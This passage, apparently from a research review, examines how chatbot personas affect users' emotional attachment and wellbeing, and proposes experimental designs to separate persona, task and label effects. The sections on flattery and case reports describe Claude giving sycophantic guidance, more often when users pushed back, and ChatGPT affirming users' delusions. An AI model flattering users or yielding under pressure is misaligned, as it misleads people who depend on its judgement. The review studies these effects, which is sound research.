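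Both themes appeared in 93 posts, compared with about 52 expected if they were unrelated (192 × 402 / 1,482). Nearly half of the posts about work also expressed an emotional bond. Someone who spends every working day with a chatbot has plenty of opportunity to become fond of it, as Vera did after asking Claude about her dogs' food. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few busy users could have produced much of the overlap.

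Many protesters objected to the way OpenAI made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai used word lists to test whether posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights and consent, or of grief and betrayal. Of these posts, 27.7% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. Talk of grief and betrayal was not significantly more common (19.3% against 13.4%). More than half of the 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced" mentioned rights.

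Lai calls the removal of choice a key catalyst of the protest, but concedes that the data show only associations. Part of the association arises because the measures overlap in meaning: writing that a company forced a change on you is close to writing about consent, even if the two word lists share no words. More usefully, Lai finds that resentment at being overruled and grief at losing a companion appear to be partly separate. An experiment that changed people's chatbot without asking them would produce both, so measuring only anger would overstate the importance of the persona.

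Users had shaped, or at least named, Rui and Hugh, so these characters were not simply ChatGPT's default persona. Yet those users believed that the characters could not survive a change of model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who grieved because her companion or companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", but who knew of others who had transferred theirs successfully. Such personas seem to combine the user's instructions and history with the model's default manner, and only the instructions and history can move to a new model.

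Users of the companion app Soulmate reacted somewhat differently when it closed, according to earlier research that Lai summarises. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while those who felt it belonged to the app mourned it as dead. Lai found relatively few stories of moving elsewhere among the #Keep4o posts. Protesters may have felt more tightly bound to one model, but they also had a reason to stay and campaign, because ChatGPT was still running and OpenAI could reverse its decision, which it did within days.

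### How many users form such bonds

These posts show that some people form strong bonds with a general-purpose chatbot, including people who never set out to find a companion. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) drew on more than 41,000 posts and comments from the same community of people with AI partners, so the bonds are not confined to a handful of protesters. But counts of posts don't show what share of users form such bonds. The 381 accounts behind #Keep4o are fewer than one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users in spring 2025, who numbered 500 million by OpenAI's count. That figure is far too low as an estimate of attachment, because most people who miss a chatbot won't post about it in English under a particular slogan.

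The company's own figure is also a poor measure of how many people were attached to GPT-4o. Shortly before the retirement, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them wanted it only for creative work. The figure may also miss people who had loved GPT-4o but were unwilling to pay for it, gave up after August, or became attached to its successor.

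De Freitas predicts that the average user would react to a change as the people on the forums did, but less strongly. The nearest test is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, whose participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Two weeks without any AI assistant had no significant effect on their emotional state. However, the team did not ask whether they missed the chatbot, and a temporary break is easier to bear than a permanent loss. The experiment also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded anyone as attached to a chatbot as Rui's owner.

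## Surveys, usage records and case reports

Surveys and usage records cover many more users than the forum posts do. But these users also choose which product to use, what to discuss and how many hours to spend on it, so selection can distort any comparison between groups.

### An assistant and a friend

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, and interviewed 15 from each group. All had used their chatbot for at least a month and spent more than three hours a week with it. They ranked 16 roles it might play for them. The table shows the average rank of six of these roles, where 16 is the most important.

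| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

ChatGPT was mainly an assistant to its users and Replika mainly a friend, but both also served as advisors, a role that ranked third for ChatGPT and second for Replika. Some people also used Replika for help with writing or confided in ChatGPT. We can't tell from the rankings how strong a ChatGPT user's friendship with it was.

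Users of the companion app Replika reported far more emotional trust than ChatGPT users, such as willingness to admit their worst mistakes to the chatbot (a difference of 1.20 standard deviations). The two groups scored almost the same on cognitive trust, which covers taking the chatbot's advice about school and work (4.49 for ChatGPT and 4.56 for Replika). In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone had no significant effect of its own on trust, though neither this result nor the Replika comparison measures over-trust.

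Participants answered questions about their own chatbot, using whatever name they had given it, so the ChatGPT group may include both people who kept the default persona and people who had created their own.

### How alike the two groups were

Manoli and colleagues found the two groups largely similar in personality and mental health. The differences in trust and affection would be easier to attribute to the products if the same sort of people used both, but the survey is weak evidence that they do.

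In a survey with 101 people in each group, Replika users were more depressed (by 0.37 standard deviations), lonelier (0.30) and more anxious (0.27) than the comparison group. Only the difference in depression remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but all three differences were in the same direction. A survey of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones.

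The survey also included only people who used a chatbot for at least three hours a week, which would exclude most people who use ChatGPT for recipes and tax questions. If loneliness leads people to spend more time with any chatbot, this minimum will overrepresent lonely people in both groups and make the groups look more alike than the two products' users are overall.

Some other traits differed considerably. Replika users were on average almost eight years older, and had lower incomes (0.60 standard deviations) and less education (0.51). They were also more inclined to see minds in machines (0.50) and to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit (0.76). Those beliefs may have drawn them to Replika, or may have come from months of talking to it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendly chatbot led people to see AI assistants as more conscious. Adjusting for such beliefs could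 therefore remove part of the effect under study.

Even people who match perfectly on every trait in the survey may differ in ways it didn't measure. For example, one person may have just divorced, while another may simply like the idea of an artificial friend.

### Twice the dependence with no effect of persona

Selection can make a companion app appear to cause more emotional dependence than ChatGPT, even if the persona has no effect. Suppose that 30% of lonely people and 5% of other people become emotionally dependent on whatever chatbot they use. If most of the lonely people choose the companion app, a survey of 1,000 companion users and 1,000 ChatGPT users would probably find more dependence among the companion users.

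| | Lonely users | Other users | Dependent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 600, of whom 180 dependent | 400, of whom 20 dependent | 200 (20%) |
| ChatGPT | 200, of whom 60 dependent | 800, of whom 40 dependent | 100 (10%) |

Companion users are twice as likely to be dependent as ChatGPT users, but among lonely users the rate is 30% for both products. Moving companion users to ChatGPT would therefore not make them less dependent.

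In practice, the researcher has to measure loneliness with a questionnaire, which might misclassify a fifth of lonely people as not lonely and a fifth of the others as lonely. Among people who score as lonely, 26.4% of companion users and 17.5% of ChatGPT users would then be dependent. Among the rest, the figures would be 11.8% and 6.5%. She would report that companion users are more dependent even after controlling for loneliness, although in this example the type of chatbot has no effect on dependence.

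Selection can also hide a real harm. If lonely people had mostly picked ChatGPT, a companion app that made its users more dependent could look as safe as ChatGPT or safer.

### Messages, conversations and people

Estimates of how much people use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support seem to contradict each other. In the American survey that Scholich cites, 24% of people had used language models for mental health needs. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 and counted only 2.9% as emotional.

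A high figure for emotional use and a low one can both be correct if one counts people and the other counts conversations. Suppose 1,000 users each have 30 ten-message conversations in a month. If 240 of them have three emotional conversations each, with four messages about feelings in each conversation, then 24% of users have emotional conversations, 2.4% of conversations are emotional, and just under 1% of messages are about feelings. A company that wants its product to look like a plain tool can report the share of messages, and a critic can report the share of users.

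The results depend on the definition of emotional use as much as on the unit counted. Anthropic counted personal exchanges that met an emotional or psychological need, such as coaching, counselling or advice about relationships. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic's later *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This doesn't mean that emotional use doubled in a year, because the 2026 category includes questions about careers, money and the law, and keeping only one conversation per person gives occasional users as much weight as frequent ones.

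OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the company also estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that indicate heightened emotional attachment. That would be 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in spring 2025.

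*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, 2026) surveyed two groups of people in Belgium. One group was 181 first-year psychology students, 40% of whom had used a chatbot for their mental health. But more than two thirds of these users said they did so rarely, and none did so daily.

| Source | What counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Emotional or psychological needs | Conversations | 2.9% |
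| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | Asking what to do in one's own life | Conversations, one per user | About 6% |
| ChatGPT study cited by Bernaerts | Relationships and personal reflection | Conversations | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's estimate, reported by EMARKETER | Signs of heightened emotional attachment | Users in a given week | 0.15% |
| Bernaerts | Any use for mental health | Psychology students | 40% |

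Among the people who sought support, general-purpose chatbots were the most common choice. In the survey, 96% of the 73 students and 87% of the 276 members of the public used ChatGPT. Only seven members of the public used Replika, and two used Character.AI. Bernaerts recruited the public through LinkedIn, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures, so the survey may have missed people who use companion apps. Still, the default persona of a general-purpose chatbot probably reaches more people in distress than any companion's persona does.

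The students' reasons had little to do with the chatbot's personality. They most often mentioned that it was always available (63%), which would be just as true of a colder chatbot. 29% said they used it for everything, including this.

### How concentrated emotional use is

A share of conversations doesn't show how many people are involved. In the example with 1,000 users, 720 emotional conversations could come from 240 people who have three each, or from 24 people who talk about nothing else. A developer would worry about these two groups for different reasons.

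Phang and colleagues ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to search for signs such as loneliness, pet names or requests for support. No person read the conversations. The team followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, meaning anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day of the study. Of the about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

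Even among heavy users, therefore, a minority accounted for much of the emotional use. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these users' lives caused the rise.

Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that a few heavy users did not drive its results for Claude, because each kind of emotional conversation had at most 1.15 conversations per user (*Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025). But random sampling keeps this number low even if some people have many such conversations. If the sample held one conversation in 50, someone with 50 emotional conversations that fortnight would on average appear in it once. The figure is therefore compatible with a concentration among heavy users as strong as ChatGPT's.

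Phang and colleagues also surveyed heavy users and a random sample of other voice users, and received 4,076 responses. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider it one, and were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. People who called it a friend had more conversations with emotional signs, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real.

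### Default settings against custom instructions

Phang and colleagues also used these records to compare default and customised chatbots in everyday use, which few studies have done. They split the heavy users by whether they had written Custom Instructions, a ChatGPT setting where users describe themselves and how they want the model to respond. The distribution of emotional signs was similar in both groups.

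The comparison is too coarse to show that customising a persona makes no difference. It groups users who asked for short answers and metric units with users who set up the chatbot as a boyfriend, so a few strong effects could be hidden by thousands of practical settings. People also chose whether to write instructions, and everyone in the comparison was a heavy user of voice. The result does suggest that having instructions is a poor sign of emotional use.

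A comparison of text and voice in the same paper shows how misleading such groups can be. Across 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, the chatbot's own messages showed more emotional signs in the text version than in the neutral voice version or even the engaging one. The difference in ordinary use probably comes largely from what people choose to say aloud and what they choose to type.

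The trial also gives some idea of how emotional ChatGPT's default was. The text version, which was closest to the default, used more emotional wording than a voice that OpenAI had instructed to be more engaging than its usual one. The engaging voice showed more signs of emotion than the neutral voice, but the people talking to it showed no more than those talking to the neutral voice.

### Flattery in real conversations

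Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations from spring 2026 in which people sought guidance from Claude. It used a grading model to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its view when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

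These rates can't be compared with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found for Reddit quarrels, because the forum had judged all of those posters to be in the wrong, while many of Claude's users were presumably in the right.

Multiplying the shares gives a rough estimate of exposure. If 6% of conversations ask for guidance and 9% of those are sycophantic, then about one in 190 of all conversations involves sycophantic guidance, and about one in 550 involves sycophantic guidance on relationships. A typical user will rarely encounter it, but someone who asks about her partner every evening could encounter it twice a week.

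Users also have some influence on how much flattery they get. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back against it and in 9% of the others. People pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, 21% of which included pushback. Claude may give way under pressure, as Anthropic believes, but ambiguous quarrels may also lead people to argue more and Claude to give more one-sided answers.

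Anthropic, which makes Claude, used a Claude model as the grader, and people checked only a small part of its judgements. Anthropic then used the results in training. On a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, so the 25% figure describes a default persona that the company has since changed. Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed people's minds, or whom they would have asked instead.

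### Companionship on Character.AI

The best usage data on companion chatbots come from Character.AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it, and 237 of them donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

Even on a companion platform, estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend on what the survey asks. When participants had to pick one main purpose, 11.8% picked companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with the chatbots in their own words. The chat histories are also hard to interpret, because romantic or intimate role-play occurred in 68% of donated sessions, and any loneliness or love expressed in role-play may belong to a character rather than the user.

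People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), apparently in points on the questionnaire's scale. Companionship was also associated with lower wellbeing when Zhang and colleagues identified it from people's descriptions or from their chats. In the survey data, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. The intensity scale includes pride in using the chatbots as well as hours of use, so it may partly identify cheerful people who are enthusiastic about them.

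The abstract reports that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. This holds only for people who picked companionship as their main purpose. With the free descriptions, neither interaction was significant, and the one for intensity was almost zero (0.01). The chat histories showed no significant effect of intensity either.

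These results could reflect differences between people but not between Character.AI and ChatGPT, because all participants used the same platform. Those with fewer close contacts were modestly more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation smaller their network was. The invented example involves the same kind of selection, but a stronger form of it.

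Stanford HAI announced the study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which suggests that the companions cause harm. A survey at one point in time can't establish that, because unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company. The study also found no sign that the link between chatbot companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger in people with few friends (interaction effect 0.07, p = .51).

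### Which comes first

Following the same people over time can help to show whether loneliness leads to companionship or follows it. Let L be loneliness and U the use of a chatbot for company, each measured in two surveys:

L₂ = a·L₁ + b·U₁ and U₂ = c·U₁ + d·L₁.

If b is positive, people who initially used companions more were later lonelier than their initial loneliness would predict. If d is positive, people who were initially lonelier later used companions more. Both can be positive, in which case companion use and loneliness increase each other.

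*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Habits were fairly stable. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to do so a year later, and also to use them more for company and confide in them more.

The subtitle's claim that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being" is based on an indirect link through later use. People who used the chatbots more at first still used them more at the second survey, and those who used them more at the second survey had lower wellbeing in that same survey. This indirect link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of earlier use. Earlier use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing, with coefficients of only −0.03 to −0.04.

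The second link is between two answers given on the same day, so the panel data don't show which came first. Someone who became depressed in the spring may have turned to the chatbots in the summer. Zhang and colleagues found that users who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and propose that chatbots displace human company. But they measured that time only in the second survey, so these users may already have been spending less time with others before they began using chatbots.

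The reported models of later companionship use do not include earlier wellbeing, so they do not estimate d. Zhang and colleagues list Folk and Dunn (2026) among the studies that associate companion use with greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less contact with other people. Such an association could come from b, d or both.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively. The team corrected for this statistically, but could not account for unrecorded reasons for leaving.

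The panel provides better evidence of how companionship begins. Among the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Zhang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose chatbots may also become companions through repeated use. They did not recruit any participants as users of a general-purpose chatbot, but Anthropic noticed a similar change in Claude's usage records, where long conversations that started as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship.

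### Case reports

Vera, who fell in love with a customised Claude, began by asking about dog food. Other accounts of ordinary use describe much worse outcomes. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* covers users who became delusional, and OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions that a court has combined mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

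A well-documented case can establish that something happens. If the chat logs survive, they can also show what a questionnaire would miss, such as a chatbot agreeing for weeks that its user is being followed. Such a case is a good reason to test whether a default persona would do the same with other users. But a lawsuit contains allegations rather than findings, and someone who says she is addicted to ChatGPT is describing her distress, which may or may not meet a clinical definition of addiction.

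Case reports don't show how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. The New York Times reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with MIT in late 2024, so even the company had no figure for how common such attachment was under its earlier default personas.

Case reports also lack a comparison group. A man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission might have become ill that year without it, or might have had the same delusion about a television presenter. EMARKETER reports OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure doesn't show whether either condition is more common among chatbot users than among people who have never used one.

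## Study designs that could separate the effects

None of the studies described so far varied the persona, the task and the label separately on a single model. A trial that did so could show which of them makes companion users more attached than ChatGPT users, and whether the effects of a default persona are closer to those of a plain manner or a companion's persona. Some questions would still need other designs, because researchers can't assign people's preferences and only a provider can change what its ordinary users see.

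### One model with four personas

The researchers would choose one model and use a single dated release of it throughout. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), for example, describes an experiment with a film-recommendation chatbot that ran on the GPT-4o release of 20 November 2024. They would then give the model four personas:

- the shipped default, with the same instructions that the provider uses in its own app
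- a plain persona that is polite and brief and claims no feelings
- a companion persona that is affectionate and talks about itself
- a specialist persona with the manner of, say, a professional adviser.

The specialist persona should copy only a specialist's manner. If it also follows a therapy programme, or withholds answers as a tutor does, any difference could come from that method rather than the persona.

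Each participant would also get a task at random, either practical (recipes, tax) or personal (a quarrel, a worry), and would see one of three labels on the screen: "general assistant", "companion" or "specialist". That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Let Y(p, k, t) be the outcome with persona p, task k and label t, while the product's other features stay the same. The causal questions then correspond to different contrasts:

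- **Effect of the persona:** Y(companion, k, t) − Y(default, k, t).
- **Effect of the task:** Y(p, personal, t) − Y(p, practical, t).
- **Effect of the label:** Y(p, k, "companion") − Y(p, k, "general assistant").
- **Whether the persona matters more in personal conversations:** the effect of the persona with the personal task minus its effect with the practical one.

Comparing outcomes for users of the default chatbot and users of a plain version shows how the default's existing manner affects people. Comparing outcomes for users of a companion version and users of the default shows what would happen if a developer made the default more like a companion. Most past trials compared two modified versions, so they could not measure either effect.

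To measure the effect of a whole product, researchers could add a group that uses a real companion app and compare it with people who use the fixed model with the companion persona, the personal task and the "companion" label. Any difference between the two groups would come from the app's other features or its underlying model.

To test whether a persona's effect depends on the task, researchers should assign the task as well as the persona. In a field experiment reported in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,586 newly registered users of Agnes AI, a general-purpose chatbot from Singapore, either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one. In the first session, the warm persona increased the number of messages exchanged by 16.0% among users who opened with small talk or a personal matter, and by 15.9% among those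 who opened with a question. It had no significant effect among users who opened with a job, such as making an image. This suggests that a persona's effect depends on the task, but users chose their own opening request, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of people who make each request.

Labels need similar care. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment that used prompts to change GPT-4.1's style and hid names such as "extraverted assistant" because they could have influenced participants' answers. The researchers later revealed the personalities and asked whether this changed anyone's preference. In the 24-combination trial, researchers would instead vary the label, so a chatbot with a companion's manner would sometimes be labelled "general assistant".

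### Keeping warmth, agreement and accuracy apart

A companion persona is usually both warmer and more agreeable than a plain one, and it may make more mistakes. If its users become more attached and also accept more bad advice, the 24-combination trial can't show which trait caused which outcome. That would require a second experiment that varies warmth, agreeableness and accuracy independently.

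An experiment that changes warmth and agreement together would miss some of the ways they can affect trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it changed its position to suit the user. Among 224 participants, changing position lowered trust in the chatbot that paid compliments but raised trust in the neutral one. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found, in a borderline result, that agreement raised trust in an adviser's integrity less when the tone was friendly. But with about 56 people per version, Sun's experiment could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

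Agreement and accuracy are harder to separate, because a chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is also giving correct advice. Researchers can get round this by asking for the user's own answer first and then deciding at random whether the chatbot agrees. On a question with two possible answers, this gives four cases:

| | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User was right | Right advice | Wrong advice |
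| User was wrong | Wrong advice | Right advice |

When a chatbot gives wrong advice, an over-trusting user who was right may switch to the wrong answer, and one who was already wrong may become more confident. Researchers can detect the switch from the user's final answer and measure confidence by having the user place a small bet on that answer. They also need cases where the advice is right, both for users who were initially right and for those who were wrong, to calculate d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. By also randomising whether the replies are warm or plain, researchers can test whether warmth makes either effect of wrong advice more common.

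The next table pairs each outcome with the trait most likely to affect it, a behaviour to record, and a check on the replies.

| Outcome | Trait | Behaviour | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Warmth | Returning to the chatbot once payment has stopped | Warmer wording, but the same facts and verdicts |
| Sycophancy-driven errors of judgement | Agreement | What users write to the other person in a quarrel that independent readers have also judged | More approval, but the same tone and facts |
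| Over-trust | Accuracy | Switching to a wrong answer, or betting on one | The intended share of errors, but the same tone |

All three outcomes should be measured in every group, since warmth might increase over-trust and agreement might increase attachment. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial that does this for a different feature, memory. Researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot with no memory, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that already had their background information, and studied whether memory made people feel closer to the chatbot, share more intimate details or accept incorrect information.

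Questionnaires would be useful alongside the behavioural measures, but they need separate scales for different outcomes. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that answers to a trust questionnaire fell into two related but distinct groups, closeness and reliance, which a single trust score would mix. Existing scales may also miss what users mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that scores on dependence scales did not match participants' own accounts of being dependent. Those accounts suggested that frequency of use and changes in habits may be better signs of dependence than session length. Researchers should therefore record how often people use the chatbot as well as how long each session lasts.

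### Checking that only one trait changed

Making a chatbot warmer can also make it more sycophantic, as happened with the steering vector trained by Kirk and colleagues. A study can separate content from style by having the model write an answer without any persona, then using a second call to rewrite it in a warm or plain tone. A checker rejects any pair of replies whose facts or verdicts differ. This works well for single replies. In a live conversation, users may confide more in a warm chatbot, so after a few turns the two versions are answering different messages. This difference is part of the effect of warmth, but it makes the replies harder to compare.

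Before the study begins, researchers should test every persona on the same set of messages and score the replies for warmth, agreement, errors, length and refusals. They should also check whether the specialist personas disclose that they are AI. If a persona such as "Dr Lee" does so less often than the default, users may believe they are talking to a person, and that belief could affect the results along with the persona's other traits.

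*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) provides a template for such a check. It describes an audit of 16 language models under six conditions, including professional personas and neutral controls. Each combination of model and condition had 50 conversations with the same four questions, for a total of 19,200 replies. The four replies in a conversation share a history, so treating them as independent tests would make a difference between personas look more certain than it is.

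Participants should also rate the chatbot, because they can notice changes that the researchers did not intend. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people whose chatbot had a memory scored it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33.0 for people whose chatbot had none, which confirmed that they had noticed the memory. The ratings also showed that friendliness alone made a chatbot seem to remember people.

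### How many people the trial needs

Small effects need large samples. Let d be the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. With two equal groups, a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the total number of people is

N = 4 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d² = 31.4 / d².

For d = 0.10, N is about 3,140.

An interaction needs four times as many. Suppose the companion persona raises attachment by 0.15 standard deviations in personal conversations and by 0.05 in practical ones. The interaction is 0.10, the difference between two differences. Each of the four averages behind it comes from only a quarter of the participants, and the errors in all four add up. The formula becomes

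N = 16 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d² = 125.6 / d²,

or about 12,560 people.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by also measuring the outcome before the trial. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of r, they need 1 − r² times as many people, which is 51% when r = 0.7. They will also need to recruit extra people to replace those who drop out.

| | Difference of 0.10 between two groups | Interaction of 0.10 in a two-by-two design |
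|---|---|---|
| No earlier measure | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| Earlier measure, r = 0.7 | About 1,600 | About 6,400 |
| The same, with 20% dropout | About 2,000 | About 8,000 |

Recruiting more people makes up for the lost numbers but not for any bias, which arises if different kinds of people leave different groups.

A correlation of 0.7 between starting and final scores is realistic for loneliness. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start very strongly predicted loneliness at the end (coefficient 0.88). Attachment is harder to measure at the start, because people cannot be attached to a chatbot they have not used. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the gap in separation distress had appeared by the end of the first week. Adjusting for a score taken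 at that point could therefore remove much of the effect researchers want to measure, which may be one reason Fang and colleagues' later analysis found no effect of condition on dependence.

Researchers could adjust for something they can measure in advance, such as people's wish for AI companionship, but it would probably predict later attachment less well. If the correlation were 0.3, the required sample would fall only from 3,140 people to about 2,860.

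The 8,000 people in the table are enough for two personas and two tasks, but not for all 24 combinations. With four personas, about 1,600 people per persona would finish. The researchers could detect a difference of 0.07 between the companion and the default, but an interaction between those two personas and the task would have to reach 0.14 to be detected. Detecting an interaction of 0.10 would take about 16,000 recruits. Testing three main outcomes with the usual strict correction for multiple tests would increase the number of recruits by another third. A team with less money should probably drop the specialist and plain personas before it reduces the number of people, because a small trial of everything would leave most questions unanswered.

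### Letting users change a preselected persona

A provider could study people who use a chatbot for their own reasons, as Li and colleagues did with Agnes AI. In that study, the warm persona increased the number of exchanges by 24.2% over 18 days. Li and colleagues don't mention any way for users to switch persona, but many general-purpose chatbots let users change the default. A more realistic experiment would therefore randomise only the starting setting. Half of the new users would start with a warm persona and half with a plain one, and anyone could change it.

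Suppose that 70% of people use the warm persona when it is preselected, and 20% when the plain one is. Attachment is 0.05 standard deviations higher in the first group. The effect of the warm persona is then

0.05 / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.10 standard deviations

among the people whose persona the preselection decides. They make up half of all users. Another 20% would use the warm persona whichever was preselected, and 30% would use the plain one. Preselection doesn't change the persona for these two groups, so the whole difference of 0.05 must come from the remaining half, where it is twice as large.

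The calculation depends on several assumptions besides random assignment:

- Preselection affects attachment only by changing which persona people use.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the preselection encourages, using the warm persona only when the plain one is preselected and the plain one only when the warm one is.
- One user's setting doesn't affect another user.
- Each person uses one persona throughout, and the provider records it correctly.

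The assumption about preselection is the easiest to violate. People may grow fonder of a persona because they picked it. Suppose changing the setting raises attachment by 0.1 standard deviations, and 30% of people in the warm group change it, compared with 20% in the plain group. This alone creates a difference of 0.01 standard deviations between the groups, which becomes an error of 0.02 in the final estimate after dividing by 0.50.

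Users may also try both personas and settle on one after a week. The provider could then report the difference between the two groups, 0.05, which can be calculated without knowing which persona each person used. A developer choosing a default also needs this figure, because it includes the people who change the setting.

Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 12,560 users, or 8,000 with a good baseline measure, allowing for 20% dropout. Agnes AI had 150,000 daily users within four months of launch, so even a fairly small provider could run the experiment. Getting users to answer questions about attachment would be harder. Usage records cover everyone, but heavier use doesn't necessarily indicate attachment. Among Agnes users who opened with a question, the warm persona also raised the number of files created by 18.7%, so those users may have been getting more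 done rather than growing attached.

The experiment should also last longer than a typical product test. The warm persona increased sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six. The evidence for this growth was weak because the later effects differed from the first only at the 10% significance level, but a one-week test could not have detected it.

### Asking people what they want before assigning it

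A study that randomises which persona is preselected, but lets users switch, cannot estimate the effect of a warm persona on people who would choose one regardless. These people may be the most likely to become attached. To study them, researchers can ask all participants which persona they would choose, then assign personas at random regardless of their answers.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used this method to compare AI with human listeners. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI system or a stranger. They then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random, and knew which it was. Among participants who preferred AI, those who got it rated the conversation as more empathic and more enjoyable than those who got a human. Among those who preferred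 a human, AI had no such advantage. A grading model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had preferred AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

The same method would work for a warm and a plain persona. In the earlier example of selection, people who chose the warm persona would have averaged 45 points of sadness with the plain one. A survey can't measure that average, because nobody who chose the warm persona has the plain one. This experiment would measure it, and so separate the effect of the persona from selection.

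Someone who asks for a warm chatbot and gets a plain one may dislike it out of disappointment, which could distort the result. To check for this, the researchers could assign personas to another group without asking what they prefer. If the plain persona did worse only among people who had asked for something else, disappointment would be a likely cause.

People's preferences may come from earlier exposure. In a study by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of people who had talked to AI for five minutes said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues also used data from the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, and found that daily conversations moved people's preferences towards AI only when the topics were personal. Some of what appears as selection in a survey may therefore be an effect of earlier chatbot use.

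### Crossovers, rollouts, withdrawals and mediation

Other designs are cheaper or easier to arrange, but their results are harder to interpret.

| Design | What it can identify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover trial | How the same person responds to two personas | Effects of the first persona last into the second period |
| Staggered rollout | The effect of a real change while some users are still waiting for it | The change includes a new model, or its effect grows with time |
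| Withdrawal trial | What established users gain or lose without the chatbot | Everything goes at once, and attached users refuse to join |
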